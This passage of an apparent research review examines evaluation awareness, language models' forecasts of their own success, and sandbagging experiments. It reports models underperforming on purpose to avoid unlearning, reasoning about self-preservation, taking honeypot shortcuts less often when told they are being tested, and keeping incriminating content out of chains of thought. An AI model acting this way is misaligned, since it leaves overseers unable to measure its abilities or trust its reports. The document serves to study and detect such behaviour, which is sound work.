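Members of the public typed the WildChat prompts and researchers prepared the MASK prompts, so the two sets differ in tone, layout and subject as well as purpose. A probe could therefore separate them even if it had learned only what benchmark questions usually look like.

Heidari and colleagues have a partial answer to this. They did not derive the direction from benchmark questions at all, only from the sixteen pairs about users and evaluators, and it carried over to a benchmark that it had never seen. But Nemotron is a reason for doubt. At the last token, its probe worked best in the earliest layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8, and then dropped to around chance. Early layers are closest to the wording of the prompt, so this is where one would expect a signal based on surface features. (When the researchers averaged over all the tokens,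 Nemotron's middle layers separated the prompts too.)

How much format matters seems to depend on model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. A larger model then sorted the explanations. In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the prompt's format or artificial-looking details, such as made-up websites. In models closer to 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out that someone was testing a particular skill.

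Explanations can be made up after the fact, so Singh and Chaudhary also traced which words in the prompt had driven the classification in two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one, which suggests that the larger model drew on more of the prompt.

They then had another model rewrite 200 prompts to remove the cues while keeping the meaning. On average, this changed the answer from "test" to "real use" for 48% of the prompts. If the rewriting preserved the meaning, nearly half of these classifications depended on how the prompt looked.

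The models in this study were asked to classify prompts, so the study can't show what they would notice unprompted. They are also small, and only the two smallest of Heidari and colleagues' models are in the same size range. The format objection is strongest for those two. It is weaker for the larger ones but still applies, because Donnelly and colleagues' model organism, which has 27 billion parameters, relied heavily on whether a prompt looked like an exam. With no system prompt, it produced its trained marker of awareness on 90.8% of MMLU questions but never on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that tests whether models refuse.

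Using format as a clue isn't a mistake in itself, since people also recognise exams by their layout. A tester could check whether a probe responds to layout alone by giving it exam questions written like casual chat and real requests written like an exam.

Donnelly and colleagues could check probes more directly, against their model organism's marker. They tried ten linear probes, including one from the earlier work that supplied Heidari and colleagues' sixteen pairs. They also tried two other methods, one that translates activations into words and one that trains a second model to answer questions about them. None predicted the marker reliably, even though this was an easy case in several respects. Awareness would presumably be harder to detect in a model that had not been trained to signal it.

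### How much a count of remarks can tell a tester

Without a reliable internal measure, testers rely on what models write, which depends heavily on the test. An image caption in Chow's article gives the evaluation awareness of Claude Opus 4.5 as nearly 80%, apparently on the same fictional scenarios that Neo Research used. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the same model spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases. The two groups may also have counted differently, and neither figure can serve as the model's general rate of evaluation awareness.

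The UK institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Donnelly and colleagues cite from an Anthropic report, shows how misleading it can be to count only spontaneous mentions of being tested. These fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, while the share of evaluations that the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. The question may have prompted some of those identifications, so 45.5% isn't a reliable measure of silent awareness either.

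In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that it measures metagaming only where the model writes it out in its chain of thought. The company also found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, which makes a low count of metagaming less reassuring.

Hobbhahn worries that every attempt to reduce evaluation awareness might only make it less visible. He also asks how far one can trust the other 80% of results when a model mentions the test in 20% of them. The share of results that mention the test can't answer this, because a model may recognise a test more often than it mentions one. The share also changes with the scenario, the judge and the model's writing habits, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model recognises a test.

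## Asking models to forecast their own success

Several groups of researchers have compared models' forecasts of their own success with the results. Knowing how accurate a model's answers are when it has nothing to gain from a false one helps researchers judge whether it distorts its answers during a test.

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and recorded the probability each model assigned to each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated, which means that options they gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer.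 Models trained only on trivia could still partly tell which arithmetic and programming problems they could solve, but their probabilities tended to be poorly calibrated on these subjects.

### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict whether they could write working programs, rather than to choose among lettered options. It used 1,140 Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench and models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The researchers showed a model each task, told it not to solve it, and asked for the percentage chance that it would succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". They used a separate prompt to have the model write the program, then checked whether it worked.

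Every model was overconfident. If anything, the warning should have lowered the forecasts, because it attached a penalty only to overestimates. A neutral wording might have produced even more overconfidence.

Most of the models still had an AUROC above 0.5, so they tended to give somewhat higher forecasts to the tasks they could do. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models did not tend to forecast better on either measure. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in general capability, and AUROC seemed to rise. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

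The researchers had to switch reasoning off for this experiment because a model that reasons first can solve a whole BigCodeBench task in its chain of thought, and its forecast would then describe work it had already done. The results therefore reflect a model's first impression of a task, which may be worse than the judgement it would reach after some thought.

### What each kind of error costs

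How much these errors matter depends on how someone uses the forecasts. Suppose two models each look at eight contracts, each for a different task. A contract pays 1 dollar if the model solves the task and costs 1 dollar if it fails, and each model can solve four of the eight tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on the four tasks it can do | 95% each | 80%, 80%, 20%, 20% |
| Forecasts on the four it can't do | 85% each | 80%, 80%, 20%, 20% |
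| Average forecast | 90% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 40 points | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Profit if it accepts above 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Profit if it accepts above 90% | 4 dollars | 0 |

Model A is badly overconfident but ranks the tasks perfectly. Model B's forecasts are right on average but useless for individual tasks, because it gives an 80% chance of success to as many tasks it will fail as tasks it will solve. If each model accepts every contract to which it gives more than a 50% chance of success, both break even. A accepts all eight, completes four and fails four, while B accepts four, completes two and fails two.

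Someone who knows A's record can tell it to accept only tasks where it forecasts a chance of success above 90%, and it then earns the maximum of 4 dollars, but no cut-off helps B. With enough past results, a developer can adjust a model's forecasts for overconfidence, but can't recover a ranking of tasks from forecasts that don't contain one.

GPT-4.1 turned out to be a much weaker version of Model A. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), a companion post, the researchers calculated what models would earn on such contracts if they could do half of the tasks. The expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

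½ × (share of doable tasks accepted) − ½ × (share of undoable tasks accepted)

so a model that could tell the two apart perfectly would earn 0.50. Taken at face value, GPT-4.1's forecasts would have it accept every contract. Both shares are then 1 and the profit is zero. With a cut-off of 97%, which the researchers chose with the results in hand, the profit rises to about 0.10, a fifth of what was possible. Even with the best cut-off, the models they tested did no better than chance when nearly all the contracts were easy or nearly all were hard.

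### Nine contracts in a row

In those calculations, Barkan and colleagues used a formula to accept or decline the contracts. They also let the models decide for themselves and learn from the outcome. In each trial, they offered a model nine contracts on the same terms, one after another. For each contract, the model stated its likelihood of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the program, and it learned in the next message whether it had gained or lost a dollar. All of this stayed in the conversation, and the researchers pointed out in the prompt that earlier failures were a sign of overconfidence.

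To make the odds exactly even, the researchers took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They then wrote out every possible sequence of nine doable and undoable tasks, of which there are 2⁹ = 512, and ran one trial for each. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, as would one that declined everything. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and had a slightly adjusted set of tasks.)

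Despite its losses, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate between the first contract and the ninth, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, though the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%, even though it had been unable to do half of the tasks offered.

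Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more because it became choosier, not because it got better at telling the tasks apart. Its AUROC did not improve along the way. Being choosier let it profit from its existing ranking of the tasks, as the 90% cut-off did for Model A. The selection of tasks probably made this easier. Every task was one that either all the models could do or none could, so a model only had to judge what is hard for language models in general, not for itself in particular.

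### Did the models act on their forecasts?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the percentages a model stated were related to its decisions. They grouped the contract decisions by how much money the model had at the time, then found the cut-off in stated percentage that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones in each group. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all of the decisions.

They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. A rational agent whose forecast sits exactly at its cut-off p doesn't care whether it accepts or declines. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, then

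p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model has earned nothing so far and accepts a contract only when it forecasts a chance of success above 80%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.8 + 0.2 · u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4, and losing a dollar weighs four times as much as gaining one. An agent that cared only about average profit would accept any contract with a chance above 50%. All of the models were risk-averse in this sense, which helps explain why a modest drop in the forecasts could go with a large drop in the number of contracts accepted.

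Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, and that the decisions were poor because the estimates were inflated. I think the evidence for rationality is somewhat weaker than it looks. Under the equation above, any cut-off strictly between 0 and 1 gives a value that rises with wealth, so that part of the check could hardly fail. The consistency of the cut-offs is more informative, but it has a simple possible explanation. Each model wrote its percentage just before its decision, on the same line, and could have fitted the decision to that number.

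### Forecasts in the middle of a task

Barkan and colleagues expected models to forecast their success more accurately as they worked on a task, just as an engineer who has spent an hour in a codebase can usually judge whether a repair will work better than one who has only read the bug report. They gave five OpenAI and five Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix a reported issue in an existing software project. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a script. It forecast its chance of success again after each call and gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

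The expectation was wrong for most of the models. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination was better after submission than after the first tool call in just four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first separated these from the tasks they would fail. On the tasks they would fail, their confidence rose more slowly but kept rising, and the gap closed. A model that has made fifty tool calls has produced a lot of work, whether or not the work is any good. Several of the Sonnet models recovered some ability to tell the two kinds of task apart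 when the prompt for the final estimate made them review what they had submitted.

This experiment allowed reasoning, because a model can't finish a SWE-bench task in its chain of thought before working with the files. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse, on both overconfidence and discrimination. Switching reasoning off therefore probably wasn't the only cause of the poor forecasts in the other two experiments. The measurements assume that the benchmark's checks are correct. If a check rejects a working repair, a confident and accurate forecast of success is counted as a mistake.

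The prompt for these tasks stated that the models were being evaluated on the accuracy of their forecasts. In the other two experiments, nobody checked whether the models recognised that they were being tested. The missing check matters less here than it would in a test of dangerous skills, because a model that recognised the test had no obvious reason to overstate its abilities. But the experiments can't rule out that it might have inferred that testers like confident answers.

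All three experiments concern Python or software repair, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would forecast its success at, for instance, planning a laboratory procedure. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, now have several successors. Given the trend among the Claude models, later ones may well forecast better, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly. The experiments also had no human programmers for comparison. Barkan and colleagues cite a study with trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which language models distinguished what they would get right from what they would get wrong about as well as people did, or better.

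### Training a model to know when to hand over a problem

Users often need a model to decide whether to attempt a task more than they need a percentage estimate of its chance of success. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. Given 722 Python problems, the small open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B chose to solve practically all of them itself and got 56% right with one attempt at each. The larger Qwen3-4B also chose to solve practically all of them and got 68% right.

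A model can keep every problem without being overconfident. It might correctly estimate that it has a 56% chance of solving each one, and keep any problem it is more likely than not to solve. Whether or not it is overconfident, its choices don't help the user guess which 44% it will get wrong.

Yang and colleagues tried to correct this through training. They first had each model attempt every training problem five times, then labelled the problem as one the model should solve or one it should hand over. In mathematics, one correct answer out of five was enough for the "should solve" label. In multiple-choice science, where a guess can succeed, the model needed three. The mathematics rule is lenient, since a problem the model solves only one time in five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being labelled "should solve".

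They then compared ways of teaching a model its own labels. One method fine-tuned the model on the labels alone, and others added a rationale written by the model itself or by a stronger one. In the reinforcement learning version, the model wrote its own rationale and decision, and received +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. Because any of this training could change what the model can do, the researchers repeated the five attempts on the test problems afterwards and judged the decisions by the new labels.

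Their main score, macro F1, combines two questions for each kind of decision: how many of the problems that got this decision deserved it (precision), and how many of the problems that deserved it got it (recall). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 is the average over both decisions. A model that keeps everything and can solve 56% has a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 1 for "solve", which makes an F1 of 0.72. Its F1 for "hand over" is 0, so its macro F1 is 0.36, which is what Qwen3-1.7B scored on the Python problems before training. The results in mathematics were as follows, with "ability kept" meaning accuracy on the problems as a share of the accuracy before training:

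| Model | F1 before training | F1 after training on labels | Ability kept | F1 after reinforcement learning | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 10.5% | 0.80 | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.80 | 100.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 89.2% | 0.77 | 101.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 84.3% | 0.75 | 100.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2.1% | 0.89 | 101.9% |
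| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 100.8% |

Fine-tuning on labels alone nearly destroyed the problem-solving ability of four of the six models. Reinforcement learning improved self-assessment in all six with almost no loss of problem-solving ability. Reinforcement learning's scores were lower in science, between 0.57 and 0.69, and fine-tuning with rationales did slightly better there for Qwen3-14B.

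One of the fine-tuned models behaved much like Model B. After training on a stronger model's rationales, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems, very close to the 81.8% it was able to solve. Yet only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had chosen to solve every problem. The version trained with reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

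The training also carried over to some problems the models hadn't trained on. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B kept 83% of the Python problems, down from nearly all, and its F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64. It still kept far more than the 58% it could solve in one attempt. On a separate set of competition mathematics problems, the trained Qwen3-4B kept 90.7% of the easiest and 5.8% of the hardest.

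Yang and colleagues also ran a study with prompts alone, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, and concluded that prompting did not produce reliable self-assessment. Their training results are limited to fairly small models, but they show that a model's stated capability can change a great deal while its actual ability stays the same. The same reward with the labels reversed might teach a model to misjudge itself just as thoroughly, without changing its skills.

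### Honest mistakes and deceit

A model that promises a working program and then fails to write one hasn't necessarily been dishonest. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overstated its chances of success, even in settings where an accurate forecast would have served it better. Suppose honest models give a badly wrong forecast on 40% of tasks and deceitful ones on 60%. One badly wrong forecast then multiplies the odds of deceit by only 1.5, so deceit remains unlikely if it was unlikely to begin with.

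GPT-4.1's contract decisions are some further evidence that it overestimated its chances of success out of ignorance rather than deceit. If it had a more accurate estimate and merely stated a higher one, it could have used the better estimate to turn down bad contracts. It kept accepting them and earned roughly nothing. This isn't conclusive, because the dollars were only numbers in a conversation and the model may have had a trained habit of accepting work.

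The power-grid developer is worried about the opposite error, where a model can do something but says it can't. I would be careful about treating a false denial as more suspicious just because the models in these experiments tended to overestimate their abilities. A model can be overconfident on average and still underrate itself on particular tasks, as any version of Model B does when it gives itself a 20% chance of success on something it can do. Also, none of these experiments covered dangerous skills, where a model may have learned to deny an ability while learning to refuse the request.

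To tell a lie from a mistake, a developer can ask the model to forecast its success on the same tasks twice, once with a reason to misreport and once without. If the forecasts are reasonably accurate without the reason, but wrong in the direction that reason favors when it is present, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. If they are equally bad both times, the simplest explanation is that the model doesn't know what it can do.

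Poor self-knowledge would also hinder a model that was trying to deceive its testers. Suppose a model would solve 60% of a test but predicts that it would solve 90%, and it aims to score 45% to look unremarkable. It deliberately fails half of the tasks and scores 30%. Barkan and colleagues think that the models they tested would undershoot by enough for testers to notice. But testers can notice only if they have an independent estimate of what the score should have been, such as an older model's result. Without one, they would conclude that the model was weak, and would underestimate its ability by even more than it had intended.

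## Tests in which a high score is said to bring bad consequences

Comparing a model's forecasts with and without a reason to misreport can help tell a lie from a mistake, and researchers have made a similar comparison with test scores. They give a model an ordinary test, such as arithmetic, after it reads that a high score will lead its developers to remove the skill or restrict the model's use. They then compare its accuracy with a control condition without the warning. If the model solves 98% of the questions in the control and 60% after the warning, it hasn't lost the ability, so something about the warning lowered the score.

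Apollo's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed this design, using a planted document about unlearning. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier version, in which Mistral Large's performance on school maths problems fell by 30% after it read that its developers would make it unlearn arithmetic if it did too well. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 also sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* (September 2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo counted deliberate underperformance on tests among the covert actions they measured in o3 and o4-mini.

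### Plain and strongly worded warnings

In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) tested how much the wording of the warning matters. The final results cover three older models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model worked as an agent with two files, one describing the test and one containing the questions, and opened the description in every trial.

In the control condition, the description stated that a low score would trigger unlearning, while the plain warning stated that a score above 50% would. The strongly worded documents described the loss in far more alarming terms, and Chaudhary selected them because they had lowered scores the most in trial runs. Each condition had 600 questions, except in coding, where each had 164. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. GSM8K consists of school maths problems and HumanEval of short programming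 tasks.

| Model | Test | Control | Plain warning | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arithmetic | 99.8 | 99.7 | 26.5 |
| | GSM8K | 94.7 | 94.5 | 17.5 |
| | MMLU | 80.3 | 80.8 | 57.3 |
| | HumanEval | 87.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arithmetic | 97.8 | 97.8 | 4.0 |
| | GSM8K | 93.2 | 93.8 | 39.8 |
| | MMLU | 81.8 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| | HumanEval | 82.9 | 87.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Arithmetic | 98.2 | 93.8 | 8.3 |
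| | GSM8K | 96.0 | 93.7 | 23.2 |
| | MMLU | 73.5 | 72.2 | 33.3 |
| | HumanEval | 86.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 |

The plain warning changed scores very little. The clearest drop was in arithmetic, where Llama got about 26 more questions wrong out of 600. The strongly worded documents cut arithmetic scores to 4.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.5% for Claude.

These two low scores mean different things. The arithmetic questions had four options, so guessing would give about 150 correct answers out of 600, and GPT-4o-mini gave 24. If it answered nearly all the questions, it must have been able to identify the right answers to avoid them so consistently. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) explains that clinical neuropsychologists draw the same inference when someone scores below chance on this kind of test.

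Claude's score of 26.5% is close to chance. Claude could have avoided some of the right answers, guessed, or picked a letter without doing the sum. The option-order paper describes something like the last of these. Llama-3-8B, when instructed to underperform, mostly favoured one answer position, which would score about 25% if the right answers were spread evenly over the four positions.

The strong wording had less effect on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and almost none on Claude's coding. Chaudhary suggests that failing a multiple-choice question is easy once the model has identified the answer, because any other letter will do. But the documents also differed between models and tests. For the coding test, Llama's document stated that even one working function would put it over the limit, whereas the limit for Claude and GPT-4o-mini was 50%. Llama's score of zero also doesn't necessarily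 mean that it sabotaged its programs. In one transcript, it wrote that it would not provide a solution and submitted no code.

### Intending to fail and failing

Sometimes a model wrote that it would fail and then answered correctly. In one of Chaudhary's transcripts, the model wrote that self-preservation came first and that it would therefore choose $25,300, but it submitted the correct answer, $23,000. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it would give a virology answer that "doesn't reinforce dangerous knowledge", then chose the correct option.

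Chaudhary calls this the intent–execution gap and measured it on the questions that GPT-4o-mini and Llama had answered correctly in the control condition. GPT-4o, with the help of a keyword list, judged whether the model's reasoning after the strong wording showed an intention to sandbag. A question counted towards the gap if the reasoning showed this intention but the answer was still correct. The gap was 4 to 8% in arithmetic, 24 to 42% on GSM8K and 42 to 78% on MMLU. In coding it was 0% for Llama and 63% for GPT-4o-mini.

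These percentages probably don't measure failed intentions. GPT-4o-mini answered about 491 of the 600 MMLU questions correctly in the control condition. With the strong wording, it got 107 of those (22%) wrong, and the other 78% all count towards the gap. The classifier must therefore have labelled practically every transcript as showing an intention to sandbag. For both models on all four tests, the share that changed to wrong answers and the gap add up to about 100%.

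One likely reason is that the classifier also flagged reasoning that showed only awareness of the evaluation, which is hard for a model to avoid after reading a document about the evaluation. If so, the reported gap is the share of these questions that the model still got right. The transcripts show that the model sometimes plans to fail but answers correctly, though the true rate on MMLU could be far below 78%. A tester who finds a plan to fail in a chain of thought still has to check the answer before concluding that the score is too low.

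### A reason to fail or an instruction to fail

Chaudhary concludes that the models failed strategically, to protect their abilities, rather than because they took the documents as instructions. The difference matters because a real test of dangerous skills wouldn't normally contain an instruction to fail. If models fail only when they read something like an instruction to fail, testers can largely avoid the problem by keeping such text out of the test. But if the prospect of losing a skill is enough to make a model fail, it might do so without any document, by inferring that prospect from what it knows about developers' safety policies.

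Some of the strongly worded documents came very close to an instruction. One set a range of scores that it presented as appropriate, and Chaudhary's own discussion mentions an explicit ban on exceeding 10%. Separating the penalty from the request would take four conditions:

| | No request for a low score | Request for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a high score | Neutral control | Request alone |
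| Penalty for a high score | Penalty alone | Both together |

Chaudhary's plain warning only threatens a penalty, while at least some of the strongly worded documents combine a penalty with alarming language. The experiment tested neither condition in the top row, because even the control threatened unlearning for a low score. This probably matters little for the plain warning, since opposite threats led to nearly the same scores, which suggests that neither had much effect. It matters more for the strongly worded documents, because an equally alarming document that penalised low scores, or carried no penalty, might also have lowered accuracy.

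Other experiments have the same difficulty. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, points out that the study that introduced the term "sandbagging" instructed its model to answer questions incorrectly when a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a test whose prompt threatens the model with deletion and also permits it to answer incorrectly.

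The Mistral Large result is better evidence that the model wasn't simply following instructions. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, included an explicit request for the model to perform at its full ability, and the model's performance still dropped. However, the researchers had written the model's earlier steps so that it would always have read the notes about unlearning. The model might also have taken those notes as a sign of what its developers really wanted.

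Chaudhary gives three arguments against obedience as the explanation. The first is that the plain warning amounted to an explicit instruction to underperform and had no effect. But the warning stated only a consequence, so its failure is weak evidence of how the models would respond to an instruction. The failure counts somewhat against the strategic explanation, since the prospect of losing the skill wasn't enough on its own to make the models underperform.

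The models may not have believed the plain warning. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) found that belief had a large effect in a different setting. They instructed Kimi K2.6 to pursue a hidden sales goal only when it was confident that nobody was watching. After it read a memo stating that monitoring was off, it withheld unwelcome facts from customers in 11% of trials. This rose to 90% once the researchers had fine-tuned it on documents that made the memo credible. Models that show no effect from a plain warning might similarly be willing to underperform if they believed it.

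Chaudhary's second argument is that the models reasoned about their own survival and not about following directions. But the documents supplied that motive, and a model could repeat it whatever the cause of its wrong answer. The third argument is that an obedient model would fail equally on easy and hard tests. That doesn't follow, because models can follow the same instruction more reliably on one task than on another.

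### Replacing the reasoning

To find out whether the reasoning caused the failures, Chaudhary took 2,419 wrong answers that GPT-4o-mini and Llama gave to questions they had answered correctly in the control condition. Chaudhary replaced the reasoning behind each wrong answer with the same model's reasoning from the control condition and checked whether the answer became correct. In 99.3% of cases, the answer became correct and the classifier had also flagged the original reasoning as sandbagging.

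However, the control reasoning already contains the solution. For the sum 385 + 898, it gives 1,283 and identifies the correct option. A model that follows this text will answer correctly whether it previously gave wrong answers to protect itself, to obey the document, or because it couldn't add. The experiment shows that the final answer depends heavily on the reasoning, which is useful to anyone who monitors chains of thought, but it can't show why the model planned to fail.

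According to the abstract, sandbagging also occurred when the chain of thought showed no trace of evaluation awareness. Going by the percentages in the paper's tables, about 3 of the 2,419 wrong answers fit this description, and all of them came from GPT-4o-mini. In one, the model calculated 180 − 21 correctly and named the right option in its reasoning, but its final answer was wrong. GPT-4o-mini also got about 13 of the 600 arithmetic questions wrong in the control condition, so three unexplained errors could easily be ordinary mistakes. They are very weak evidence for this kind of sandbagging, though it may well exist.

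### Four kinds of deliberate failure

A model underperforms strategically when it fails because of the score's expected consequences. Its scores should drop when a high score carries a penalty, even if the instructions ask for its best work, and recover when testers remove the penalty. If a model is instead underperforming out of obedience, its scores should drop when testers simply ask for a low score, even without a penalty, and recover when the developer clearly overrides that request.

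*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) used a counter-instruction of this kind to study a different question, whether a tool's soothing description changed models' reports of how aversive a task was. The effect persisted in two of the four models when they were told to disregard the description. Another model, Opus, responded by not using the tool at all, so a counter-instruction can have side effects that make the result hard to interpret.

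When a model openly declines to answer, its score is still too low, but testers can see the refusals in the transcript and count them separately from wrong answers. A model may instead give a wrong answer on purpose to keep hazardous information from the user, which is harder to recognise. Jang and colleagues use "sandbagging" only for this case, and "exploration hacking" for underperformance meant to influence the model's own training. To tell the two apart, a tester can remove all mention of training and see whether the wrong answers continue. Arithmetic questions are useful here because a model has no safety reason to answer them incorrectly.

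A role-playing model continues a story in which a threatened AI protects itself. It would probably behave the same way if the prompt labelled the scenario as fiction, or if the penalty applied to another model. A strategic model would have no reason to fail deliberately in either case.

The transcripts alone are often not enough to tell which kind is present. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists correct reasoning followed by a deliberately wrong answer as a sign of sandbagging. That pattern is good evidence that the failure was deliberate, but a model that was following instructions or playing a role could also produce it.

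### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Chaudhary's experiment on current frontier models. The closest substitute is by Jang and colleagues, who tested models up to Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. They told the models that they were in reinforcement learning and that training would reinforce their correct answers, whereas Chaudhary's scenario concerned the removal of a skill. Their control had no such text, which makes it a cleaner baseline than Chaudhary's.

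On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, this information lowered the accuracy of 11 models by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. A hint to think about the implications also had little effect, with a drop of 0.1 points. When the text also advised the models to underperform on dangerous topics, average accuracy fell by 14.6 points, and individual models fell by as much as 58 points (Gemini 3.0 Pro) and about 45 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). On a separate virology test, the same advice lowered average accuracy by only 2 points.

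This looks more like obedience than strategy, since most of the effect appeared only with the advice. In one response to another task, Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that it was failing in order to comply with the instruction, and Jang and colleagues note that some of its high rates on that task came from explicit role-play. They had another model sort the responses by motive. The sorting model was told to consider whether the tested model would have behaved the same way without the training context, which is the right question, but it had to judge from the transcript instead of running the tested model again.

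The results were less reassuring when 12 models found the information in files rather than in the system prompt. The judge labelled 17.9% of trials as underperformance meant to avoid training when the models had the least information, and 23.3% when they had the most. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 80% with the least information. Each model had only 20 trials per condition, and the figures depend on the judge's reading of motives, but they are a reason not to attribute every case to explicit advice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved differently, and with the most information it reasoned strategically in nine of 20 trials (45%) but acted on that reasoning in only one (5%).

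Haroen and colleagues also looked for models that would hide a misaligned goal from their overseers without being told to, but none of the 13 open-weight models they tried did so reliably. That fits the weak effect of plain warnings, although the search covered misconduct in general, not test scores. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautions that not observing failures in alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

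A newer model may also try to game a test while misjudging what it measures. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was entirely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the samples in which it reasoned about how to game it. Even a high score from such a model is weak evidence of what it would do if it understood the test.

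## The same task with and without signs of a test

In Chaudhary's experiments, models read that they were being tested and also that a high score would have bad consequences for them. To isolate the effect of recognising a test, researchers have to give a model the same task twice and change only how much the task looks like a test.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had just released. The task was a honeypot, an environment with a tempting shortcut that lets a model pass without doing the job as intended. In one condition, peralice added a line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

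peralice plots each rate with a 95% confidence interval. How many attempts a comparison like this needs depends on the size of the difference. If a model makes n attempts in each condition and takes the shortcut at rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

and the difference is distinguishable from chance when it is more than 1.96 times as large. For Fable 5.2's drop of 27 points, about 16 attempts per condition would be enough. A drop of 4 points, like Fable 5.1's, would take about 1,200, so a small experiment can't tell whether the line had a slight effect on the older model or none. Showing that the two models respond differently would take about 57 attempts per condition from each.

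peralice calls the work "very tentative", since it took only a couple of days. Because the runs were expensive, peralice tried only the most telling of the prompt changes from an earlier post, in an environment where the models were known to cheat. The effect could be smaller elsewhere. The post was originally titled *Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid*, but peralice changed this and, pointing to a comment by a reader, Tim Hua, wrote that the description might not be true.

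The added line tells the model that it is in a test, but it also hints that the test concerns behaviour. A line about a benchmark of programming skill would have been just as clear a sign of a test but might not have discouraged shortcuts. The experiment shows that the line changed what Fable 5.2 did, but not which part of the line was responsible.

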